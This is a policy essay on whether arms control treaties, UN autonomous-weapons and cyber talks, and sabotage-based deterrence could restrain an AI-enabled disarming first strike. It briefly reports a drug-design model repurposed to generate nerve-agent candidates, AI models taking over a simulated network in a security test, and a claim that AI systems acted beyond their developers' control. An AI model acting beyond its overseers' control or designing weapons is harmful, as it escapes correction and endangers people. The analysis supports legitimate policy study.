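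Article I of the biological convention bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins if the type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban applies regardless of where the agent came from or how it was made. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

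Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* bans developing, making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and "any military preparations" to use them. The UN Charter has no such rule about preparations. Under Article II, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless the state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

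The reference to quantities matters because nobody can observe a government's intentions. A few grams of nerve agent may well be for testing gas masks, but 100 tonnes is far more than such testing requires.

In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent on a former Russian spy in England. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that members must declare for inspection, and Novichoks were not on the lists until June 2020. Using one as a weapon was already illegal, because the ban does not depend on the lists.

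The same reasoning covers weapons designed by AI. In 2021 scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals altered a drug-design model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The scientists made none of them. A state would break the chemical convention if it made one as a weapon, and the biological convention if it made an AI-designed pathogen as a weapon.

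Neither convention bans the AI system, because a drug-design model is not a toxic chemical, a germ or equipment for delivering either. A government that used the model to design a chemical or biological weapon would already be in breach, because both conventions prohibit development. So would a government that knowingly supplied the model to help someone else's weapons programme. But no rule would require it to delete the model afterwards. The chemical convention requires a new member to declare any laboratory used since 1946 "primarily" for developing chemical weapons. A data centre used for one week to design nerve agents and for the rest of the year to design medicines would not have to be declared.

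Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that efforts to strengthen the biological convention must include risks that AI makes possible. That would help against new diseases but do little about a disarming strike, which does not need germs or poison. Against such a strike, the conventions are more useful as models of how to write a ban and check compliance.

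### With and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. Members may consult each other about suspected violations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. When Russia complained in 2022 about American support for laboratories in Ukraine, the Council rejected its request for an inquiry.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, joined it, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in an organisation called Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.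 Western governments understood the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Satellites could photograph the factories and institutes, but the Soviet government hid what they were for. A large AI project would raise the same problem, because a rival could see the data centre and its power supply but could not tell whether the project was training a medical model or one for finding submarines. Some Soviet scientists also believed that the United States was running a secret programme of its own, and without inspections they had no good way to find out that they were wrong.

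The United States remained safe despite discovering this deception 15 years late, because biological weapons did not threaten its ability to retaliate with nuclear ones. A state that was equally slow to discover a rival's decisive AI capability might have no chance to respond.

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and of the US biological defence programme. An AI treaty with inspections would meet the same objection about secrecy, since model weights are among a company's most valuable secrets.

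The chemical convention has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and their relevant industrial plants, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes the routine visits to industry as cooperative events. Inspectors also watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023.

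A member that suspects undeclared activity can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Once inspectors arrive, they negotiate "managed access" with their hosts, who may cover sensitive equipment as long as they make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in other ways.

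No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the convention has not stopped all cheating. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. The Novichok attack in England came less than six months later. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Inspections are good at confirming that a state has destroyed the tonnes of weapons it admits to, but much worse at finding the small amount needed for an assassination. An AI model is even easier to hide than that small amount.

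The rules for challenge inspections would also fail against software. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let them onto the site. Five days is ample time to move a model elsewhere and wipe the disks, but not long to clean up a chemical plant, where traces can survive in pipes and soil. Inspectors may check lorries leaving the site, but they may not search the staff, one of whom could carry the model's weights out on a small drive. The hosts may also log off their computers to protect secrets, which matters little at a chemical plant but would stop inspectors at an AI laboratory from examining what they came to see.

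### Giving up weapons that barely existed

Between 1966 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and so soften roads and wash out river crossings on North Vietnamese supply routes. *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, a secret White House analysis from 1974, describes the results as limited and impossible to measure. The operation caused an outcry once it became public, and in 1973 the Senate voted 82 to 10 for a treaty against environmental warfare.

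The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty in 1975, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text the next year by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* lists 78 parties. The treaty text, published as the United Nations' *Convention on the prohibition of military or any other hostile use* (1978), covers any technique that changes the earth or outer space by deliberately manipulating natural processes. States may develop such techniques but may not use one as a weapon against another party if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe".

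Any one of these three effects is enough. The negotiators agreed on their meanings in a separate document, which ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) summarises. Widespread means covering several hundred square kilometres, long-lasting means lasting for months, or about a season, and severe means seriously disrupting or harming people's lives, the economy, natural resources or other property.

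The American government favoured such a threshold because it would leave small-scale rainmaking legal. The Defense Department wanted to keep that option, while the State Department wanted to ban every hostile use. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Henry Kissinger advised President Ford to start with the Defense Department's position. He thought the military case for rainmaking was weak, but that other countries might not be able to detect it. He warned that critics would accuse the United States of banning everything "except the things we know how to do and have done".

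The rest was easy to give up. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense* (1974) found no militarily useful way to modify the oceans, the earth's crust or the upper atmosphere, and described the state of the art in modifying rain and fog as minimal. Guhin added that rainmaking works only if the right clouds appear at the right moment in a battle, that nobody could control an earthquake or tsunami, and that a state that altered the climate might ruin its own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no treaty, but accepted that this one would do no serious damage. Every agency opposed limits on research, and the Defense Department wanted its research to continue in case a rival made a breakthrough.

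Disturbing the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, might have helped an attacker carry out a disarming strike. The Defense Department thought it could disrupt radio communications and the detection of missile launches. Guhin left this technique out of the treaty options and suggested further study. The final convention covers it anyway, since the negotiators listed changes in the ionosphere among the effects they had in mind. A party that blinded another's warning system in this way would probably break the convention, even if an AI system had worked out how to do it. The convention would not prohibit blinding the system with malware, because malware does not manipulate a natural process.

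The complaint procedure is weak. If a party asks, the UN Secretary-General must convene a committee of experts within a month. The experts may establish facts but may not vote on matters of substance, so if they disagree, they report all their views. A party can also complain to the Security Council, where it may again meet a veto. The parties have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. When the Secretary-General asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than ten said yes.

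No state is confirmed to have broken the convention, but this is poor evidence that it works, because no state has found a way to make hurricanes or earthquakes useful in war.

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is a narrower ban on a weapon that armies had not yet used. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if the lasers sometimes blind someone by accident. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, calls the protocol a major exception because states usually ban a weapon only after it has done great harm. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms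 Control*, consider the protocol a success and attribute this to the clear line it draws.

Armies could do without blinding lasers because they have many other ways to stop a soldier, but a decisive AI capability would be the most valuable weapon a state could own. These two advance bans are therefore weak precedents for banning one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better precedent, because both sides wanted missile defences and gave most of them up to stop the other from having them. Judging by the environmental convention, governments negotiating an AI treaty would probably insist on continuing their research and on exempting whatever they already do, such as searching satellite images for missile launchers.

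### A purpose clause for AI

A clause modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention could restrict AI systems according to their purpose: "No party shall develop, acquire or keep an AI system for the purpose of disabling another state's means of retaliation." It would apply from the first day of a project, would not restrict ordinary commercial models, and would not require the parties to agree on a test of how dangerous a model is. A clause modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would restrict AI systems according to what they can do, which is hard to measure.

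Dual use would cause the first difficulties. An AI system that tracks submarines can also protect merchant ships, and one that finds flaws in software can also help fix them. A general-purpose model has no particular military purpose until someone gives it a task. The OpenAI models that took over the British AI Security Institute's simulated network, for example, were not built specifically to attack networks.

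The clause would also forbid something that governments now consider legitimate. The United States had already renounced biological weapons when the biological convention opened for signature. But American nuclear plans have long included attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, partly to limit the damage in a war that has already begun. The United States would have to give up part of its nuclear strategy or obtain a wartime exception, and any system it kept for wartime could also carry out a first strike.

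Proving a forbidden purpose would be harder than it is for chemical weapons, where a stockpile of 100 tonnes of nerve agent is itself evidence. One copy of a model is enough for either a peaceful or a hostile use. The best evidence might instead be the equipment and data used with the model. A second sentence could ban "data, simulators and connections to weapons that have no justification for peaceful or protective purposes". A detailed simulator of a rival's launch-order network, or a direct link between a submarine-tracking model and the missiles that would attack the submarines, would be hard to justify on those grounds.

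This version is much better, but the evidence would be held in some of the most secret parts of a government. A state could also delay assembling the weapon. Converting a pesticide plant to make nerve agent takes time and leaves traces, whereas a government could connect a permitted AI model to its targeting systems shortly before an attack. Other states would depend heavily on spies and defectors, as they did with the Soviet biological programme.

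Late detection is the most serious problem. Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies together have the same chance of discovering a secret programme each month, independent of previous months. The shorter the programme, the higher that monthly chance must be for them to be likely to discover it before it finishes.

| Time the secret programme needs | Monthly chance of discovery that gives a 90% chance overall |
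|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.9% |
| 2 years | 9% |
| 6 months | 32% |

If checks had a 1.9% chance each month of exposing a programme, they would almost certainly expose one that lasted ten years but would have only about an 11% chance of exposing one that lasted six months. Even timely discovery would not be enough if the accused state could argue about the purpose of its software until the system was ready.

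A purpose clause could still be useful. It would make an openly announced disarming programme illegal. If the programme were secret, engineers and officers who objected to it would have a clear rule to cite, and allies could refuse to take part. But a state that feared for its survival would be unwise to rely on the clause alone.

### The trouble with banning an outcome

A treaty could avoid arguments about purpose by banning a result, for example "any AI that gives a state a decisive strategic advantage". Compliance lawyers have a strong objection to this. People can obey a law only if they can tell in advance what would break it, and a court can enforce it only if someone can prove a breach. Nobody knows which training run will produce a decisive capability. Until one does, developers can sincerely say that their system will fall short, and they can describe and test it in ways that support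 that claim. The breach becomes obvious once the capability exists, but by then the other parties may be unable to do anything about it.

A state breaks the environmental convention only when its attack has harmed another party and the effects reach the threshold. This defect is tolerable for an artificial storm, because the victim's army and allies would survive it, but not for a disarming strike.

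Defenders of an outcome ban can reply that the law often forbids an outcome and then adds simpler rules to prevent it. Causing death by dangerous driving is a crime, but drivers can also be fined for speeding when nobody dies. Similarly, the chemical convention bans all poisons, including those nobody has thought of yet, and also lists specific chemicals to guide company declarations and inspections. An AI treaty could combine a broad ban on decisive capabilities with specific limits, such as a cap on computing power. It could also require developers to show that a system was safe before they trained it, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine, so that uncertainty about where the danger begins would count against the developer.

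This reply answers the objection about enforcement as long as the specific limits keep up with the technology. Under the chemical convention's simplified procedure, a change to the lists takes effect 180 days after members learn of its approval. That could be too slow for AI, so members of an AI treaty would have to let an expert body tighten the limits within days or weeks.

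## UN talks on autonomous weapons and cyber operations

The United Nations hosts two long-running sets of talks on weapons that depend mainly on software. One concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In November 2026 governments gave these talks until 2028 to produce an international instrument, which could be anything from a treaty to a declaration. The other concerns what states may do to each other's computer networks. It has produced eleven voluntary norms and a permanent forum.

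### Talks that need everyone's consent

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the framework treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Each party chooses which of the Convention's protocols to accept, so a government can insist on weaker wording for a protocol and still refuse to join it. The Convention has no inspectors, and a party can leave on a year's notice unless it is at war.

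The main alternative is for willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. After the CCW's parties agreed only on partial limits on landmines in 1996, other governments negotiated a full ban in Oslo the next year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could still protect many civilians, but it would not govern a first strike if the countries able to carry one out did not join.

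In 2023 the parties to the Convention asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group met for 30 days over the next three years. Support for turning its draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was ready for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, 76 countries wanted negotiations (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Seventy of them were parties to the Convention. They made up 55% of all parties, which would have been enough to start negotiations under majority voting.

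### What the experts agreed and what they removed

The experts adopted their non-binding final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. It describes what an autonomous weapon is, calls for human judgement and control, rules out systems that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and recommends ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The day before, the group had removed the provision that came closest to limiting possession. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep only the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records why the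 chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dropped the paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, but Brazil expected future talks to return to the subject.

Russia, the United States and some other countries insisted on further changes, according to Human Rights Watch. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or whether people can predict and explain what a weapon does. It also refers to the law of armed conflict, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. This last change matters for a first strike because the narrower text leaves out the UN Charter's rules on whether a state may attack at all.

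### Why governments disagree about a treaty

The United States thinks existing law governs autonomous weapons and that experts should work out how to apply it in more detail. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, shows that the American delegation was willing to continue the talks. It praised the agreed definition, asked for more meeting days each year, and suggested smaller groups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons, as a confidence-building measure. However, Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

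Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for imposing new restrictions in advance. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does to civilians, and that each state should decide how its people control them. It also opposed moving the subject to another forum. Türkiye went further in a statement shortly before the experts adopted their report. According to a United Nations transcript, it did not want the group's work to become even a step towards a binding treaty.

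China said much less, but it supported developing rules within the Convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. In earlier papers it had favoured banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few armies would want one. Among other things, the weapon had to be impossible to switch off once launched and able to expand its own abilities beyond what people expected.

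States that want a treaty reply that general rules leave too much to each army's interpretation. Austria warned that countries would each develop their own approach, and that another round of discussion would not settle questions still open after ten years of talks. South Africa also wanted negotiations, though only within the Convention, where the major military powers take part. Switzerland favoured a binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding rules with political commitments.

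The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot predict, and restricts the rest. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the ICRC gave a newer reason for urgency in November, saying that AI systems had shown during the year that they could act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them.

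The ban on indiscriminate attacks already applies to a drone that cannot tell soldiers from farmers, whether or not the drone is autonomous. But the ban does not specify how long a drone may search for targets alone, or over how large an area. A specific treaty could set those limits, but compliance would be hard to check because the same drone may need a person's approval under one software setting and not under another. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, notes that public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

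### The compromise of 21 November 2026

The Convention's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots had asked the conference to allow one year for negotiating a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

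The conference instead gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group will develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

Diplomats often choose a word like "elaborate" because governments can read it differently. Those that want a treaty can treat the next two years as negotiations in practice, and those that oppose one can say they have agreed only to write guidance. News reports also differed. ABC Color wrote that the countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, while Khaama Press wrote that they had failed to do so.

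The mandate still goes further than the previous one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule will apply again in 2028, and the compromise gives opponents no new reason to accept binding rules. If they refuse, supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by a vote. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

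### Testing the definition against a disarming strike

The December 2025 draft describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a person sets the type of target beforehand. Weapons that only damage objects also count, even though diplomats call the category "lethal".

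Hours before the experts adopted their report, the chair put on record the group's understanding that the final definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on purpose. A definition based on capability avoids the difficulty of proving intent, and it covers a drone whose owner promises never to use its autonomous setting.

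The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that officers have identified, such as a particular formation. A system that chooses its targets within a class falls under the definition. A swarm ordered to destroy any missile truck in a province would therefore count as autonomous, while one sent against a particular column of trucks might not.

A decisive AI capability would probably combine several systems, and many of them fall outside this definition.

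| Part of a disarming strike | Does the definition cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that hunt missile trucks across a region | Yes | They choose targets within a class |
| Interceptors that fire at missiles without human approval | Probably | Objects count as targets |
| AI that locates submarines for officers to attack | No | People select the targets |
| Malware that cuts off launch orders | Unclear | States may not agree that code is a weapon |
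| AI that guides nuclear warheads | Probably not | The Convention deals with conventional weapons |
| AI that designs new weapons or better AI | No | It does not attack anything |

The third row shows the most serious gap. Finding submarines is among the hardest parts of a disarming strike, and if an AI system found them, people would still decide whether to attack. The attacker could then destroy the submarines with ordinary torpedoes.

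Even a treaty that required a person to approve every target would hardly slow such a strike. If the attacker had 300 targets and an officer needed 30 seconds to approve each one, 15 officers could approve them all in ten minutes. The officers might approve the machine's list with little scrutiny, but a rival could not prove that from outside.

Most of the weapons that the definition does cover would be legal under the currently proposed rules. Drones that hunt missile trucks attack military objects, often far from towns, so their users could probably comply with the law of armed conflict. The most relevant restriction in the December draft was that states "should" limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it may carry out by itself. A low limit on the number of attacks would hinder a large autonomous strike. But the limits were meant to keep a weapon's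 effects under control, so a state could set a high number for targets with no civilians nearby. The word "should" also makes the limits a recommendation rather than a requirement.

The talks could still reduce the danger of accidental war. If a state must be able to switch off its autonomous weapons and keep them within a defined area, a software error near a rival's submarine base is less likely to turn into a battle. In Schelling's model, such limits lower the chance that the other side attacks by mistake, but not the value of a deliberate first strike.

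### The duty to review new weapons

Many states must already examine a weapon before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including China, Russia, Britain and France. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not.

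The United States has nevertheless reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own military rules, which it can change without breaking a treaty. Some lawyers think customary law requires every state to conduct reviews, but others disagree. Türkiye stated for the record in September that it would review autonomous weapons only according to its own obligations and did not accept the report's wording as settled customary law.

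Article 36 covers weapons at an early stage, as a rule against a decisive capability would need to. Reviewers check whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects, and whether a treaty bans it outright. The weakness of Article 36 is that reviewers do not consider whether the weapon would make a rival afraid of being disarmed.

An AI-guided torpedo that could find and sink missile submarines would easily pass a review under the law of armed conflict, because a missile submarine is a military object, its crew are combatants, and civilians are seldom nearby. Greater accuracy would make the torpedo both easier to approve and more useful in a disarming first strike. The smaller nuclear warheads that Pimpale expects an attacker to use against missile silos would likewise be easier to defend legally, because they would kill fewer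 civilians.

Article 36 also mentions "any other rule of international law", so one could argue that reviewers must consider the UN Charter. That would rarely change the result, because whether an attack is lawful under the Charter depends on who started the war. A country could lawfully use the same torpedo to defend itself, and reviewers judging it in peacetime cannot know which war it will be used in.

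AI also makes weapons reviews more difficult. Governments may treat a model that only analyses sonar recordings as intelligence software rather than a means of warfare, so nobody reviews it until someone connects it to a weapon. Developers also update models often, and an update may change what a weapon attacks. The United States and France told the September meeting that the group still had to work on reviews of modified systems.

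Article 36 does not require a state to show its reviews to anyone, so a rival would learn nothing from a favourable result, and a state that skipped a review would probably not be caught.

A government could add a question about stability to its own weapons reviews. The United States once had a similar law, which from 1975 required the executive branch to tell Congress how major weapons programmes would affect arms control. Critics complained that the statements mostly defended the weapons, as might be expected when the government that wants a weapon also assesses it. An arms control agency with some independence, or a committee of the legislature, might do better. But even an honest review could conclude that a weapon was destabilising and still worth having, because the reviewing state would hold the advantage.

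### Eleven norms for cyberspace

The UN process on cyber operations began in 1998, when Russia proposed a resolution on information security. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states use information technology. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them.

Under most of the norms, governments should cooperate on security, exchange information about criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, and consider all the evidence before blaming another state for an attack. They should also protect their own critical infrastructure and help other states whose infrastructure comes under attack. The remaining five norms are more relevant to a disarming strike.

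| What the norm asks of a state | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Do not damage critical infrastructure or disrupt its services to the public | Attacks on purely military networks |
| Do not harm another state's computer emergency response teams | Attacks on the military staff who run warning systems |
| Do not knowingly let others use your territory for unlawful cyber operations | Operations that the state considers lawful |
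| Protect supply chains and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools | Keeping such tools for the state's own use |
| Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly | Keeping some flaws secret for later attacks |

The norm on critical infrastructure is the most important of the eleven, but two qualifications narrow it. It covers only operations that a state conducts "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it adds little to what the law already forbids. The norm also protects infrastructure for the services it provides to the public, such as electricity, water or banking. A military network for communicating with submarines provides no such service, so the norm would not apply to a direct attack on it. The norm would apply if the attacker reached that network by disabling a telephone company or power grid that civilians also used.

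The norm also does not address intrusions that have not yet done damage. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had gained access to communications, energy and water companies to disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied this. If the agencies are right, the group was only preparing to do what the norm prohibits. A state could hide in a rival's command networks in the same way for years.

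None of the eleven norms limits what a state may possess. A government could train a model that breaks into the best-defended networks, as OpenAI's models did in the British test of December 2026, and keep it for military use. The government would go against the norms only by using the model in one of the ways they describe, or perhaps by doing nothing to stop it from spreading.

States have also ignored the norms. In December 2015, less than six months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility. The norms are voluntary, so breaking one does not in itself violate international law, although the same operation may violate a binding rule on sovereignty or the use of force. The norms still give other governments an agreed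 standard to cite when they condemn an attack or impose sanctions.

### A permanent forum for cyber talks

A working group open to all UN members discussed from 2021 to 2025 how to apply the norms and whether to add to them. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) describes a meeting on 10 July 2025 at which 22 speakers were still due to comment on a revised draft. The group then adopted its final report by consensus and created a permanent Global Mechanism, which was to hold its first organisational session by March 2026, according to Digital Watch. Before the mechanism was created, governments had needed a new mandate every few years to continue the talks, and at one stage rival American and Russian proposals led to two groups working at the same time.

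The Global Mechanism can discuss new threats, including AI, and propose further norms. It has no power to investigate an attack or impose penalties, and it too works by consensus. The final report left the norms voluntary.

Russia and several partners have asked for a binding treaty on information security, while the United States and its allies have preferred to apply existing law and the norms. Russia has long wanted international rules to cover information as well as computer networks, which many Western governments suspect would help states censor their critics. Its position is almost the opposite of the one it takes on autonomous weapons, so a country's support for a treaty on one kind of software is weak evidence that it would accept limits on another.

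The working group's most useful result for a crisis may be a directory, opened in 2024, of officials whom governments can contact about a serious cyber incident. More than 100 states have joined. If an AI system operated by criminals disrupted a military network, the affected government could use the directory to ask the country where the attack seemed to originate for an explanation. This would give China and the United States a channel for cyber incidents, though neither would have to use it or tell the truth. The directory is also not designed for decisions that a government must make within ten minutes.

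### Who endorsed the 2026 declaration on military AI

Governments have also tried to agree on principles for all military uses of AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the UN. These principles would cover the intelligence and planning software that the autonomous weapons talks leave out.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed its declaration at the close, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including both of them, had supported a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a document in Seoul in 2024.

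The 2026 declaration sets out 20 principles, including that people must remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, chains of command should be clear, and armed forces should assess risks and test their systems thoroughly. States should also tell each other how they oversee military AI, where this is consistent with national security. A country could follow all of this and still build a system for disarming a rival. Thorough testing and a clear chain of command would make such a system more reliable.

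The Seoul document had gone further on nuclear weapons, calling for human control over all actions critical to decisions about using them. Such control would reduce the risk of a machine starting a nuclear war, but it would not stop human leaders from ordering a first strike on the advice of an AI system.

The United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. An early version contained a similar passage on nuclear weapons, which the United States removed before other countries joined.

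These documents are all political commitments, so refusing to endorse one does not free a country from any legal duty. Even so, the two countries most likely to build a decisive AI capability both declined to endorse principles that would have required very little of them. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister at the time of the A Coruña summit, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind their adversaries if they accept them.

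## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

UN talks can restrain only the governments that accept their results. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on threats instead. Under its proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and a government that expects sabotage may decide not to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack on the other without being destroyed in return.

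### Why states might turn to sabotage

In their 2025 defence of the plan, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no major power would do nothing while a rival built superintelligence. If only one state had it, that state might overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents, and those countries could not rely on its promises. Russia, for example, would not be much reassured by an American promise to use the system peacefully. Russia would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of the system, so it would have a reason to stop the project either way.

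States also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they would not need a new policy to begin sabotage.

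The proposal describes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. A state could start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney thinks China is far less likely to take the severe steps than the mild ones.

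Several measures are meant to stop these threats from leading to war. Governments would tell each other which activities they would respond to, and refine these limits through regular talks. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. Inspections, with some help from AI, would distinguish a dangerous project from one that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

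*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the current state of affairs, because the AI powers can already sabotage each other's projects. A TIME article by the same writers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is more cautious and expects MAIM to become the default as countries recognise the danger. The cautious version fits the evidence better. The means of sabotage exist, but a threat can deter a government only if that government believes someone is making it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

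*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a voluntary moratorium, in which countries would agree to stop once AI became dangerous enough. Armed forces want some of the very abilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking. Even if governments signed a treaty, each would suspect the others of continuing in secret unless it could check. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals would also want a way to stop violations, which they think sabotage provides, and that the fear of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections. This is a good argument against a moratorium that nobody enforces, but a much weaker one against a treaty with inspections and penalties, because the more stable forms of MAIM would need most of the same inspections.

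### What a rival can see

A state that wants to sabotage a project in time has to know how far the project has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) explains why this is difficult. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which they cannot photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

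Progress may also come in bursts, faster than agencies can report it. The work is spread across many companies and sites, and Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to release false information to make its project look less advanced. Spying could also raise tensions, because files that show a rival's progress can help the country that steals them catch up.

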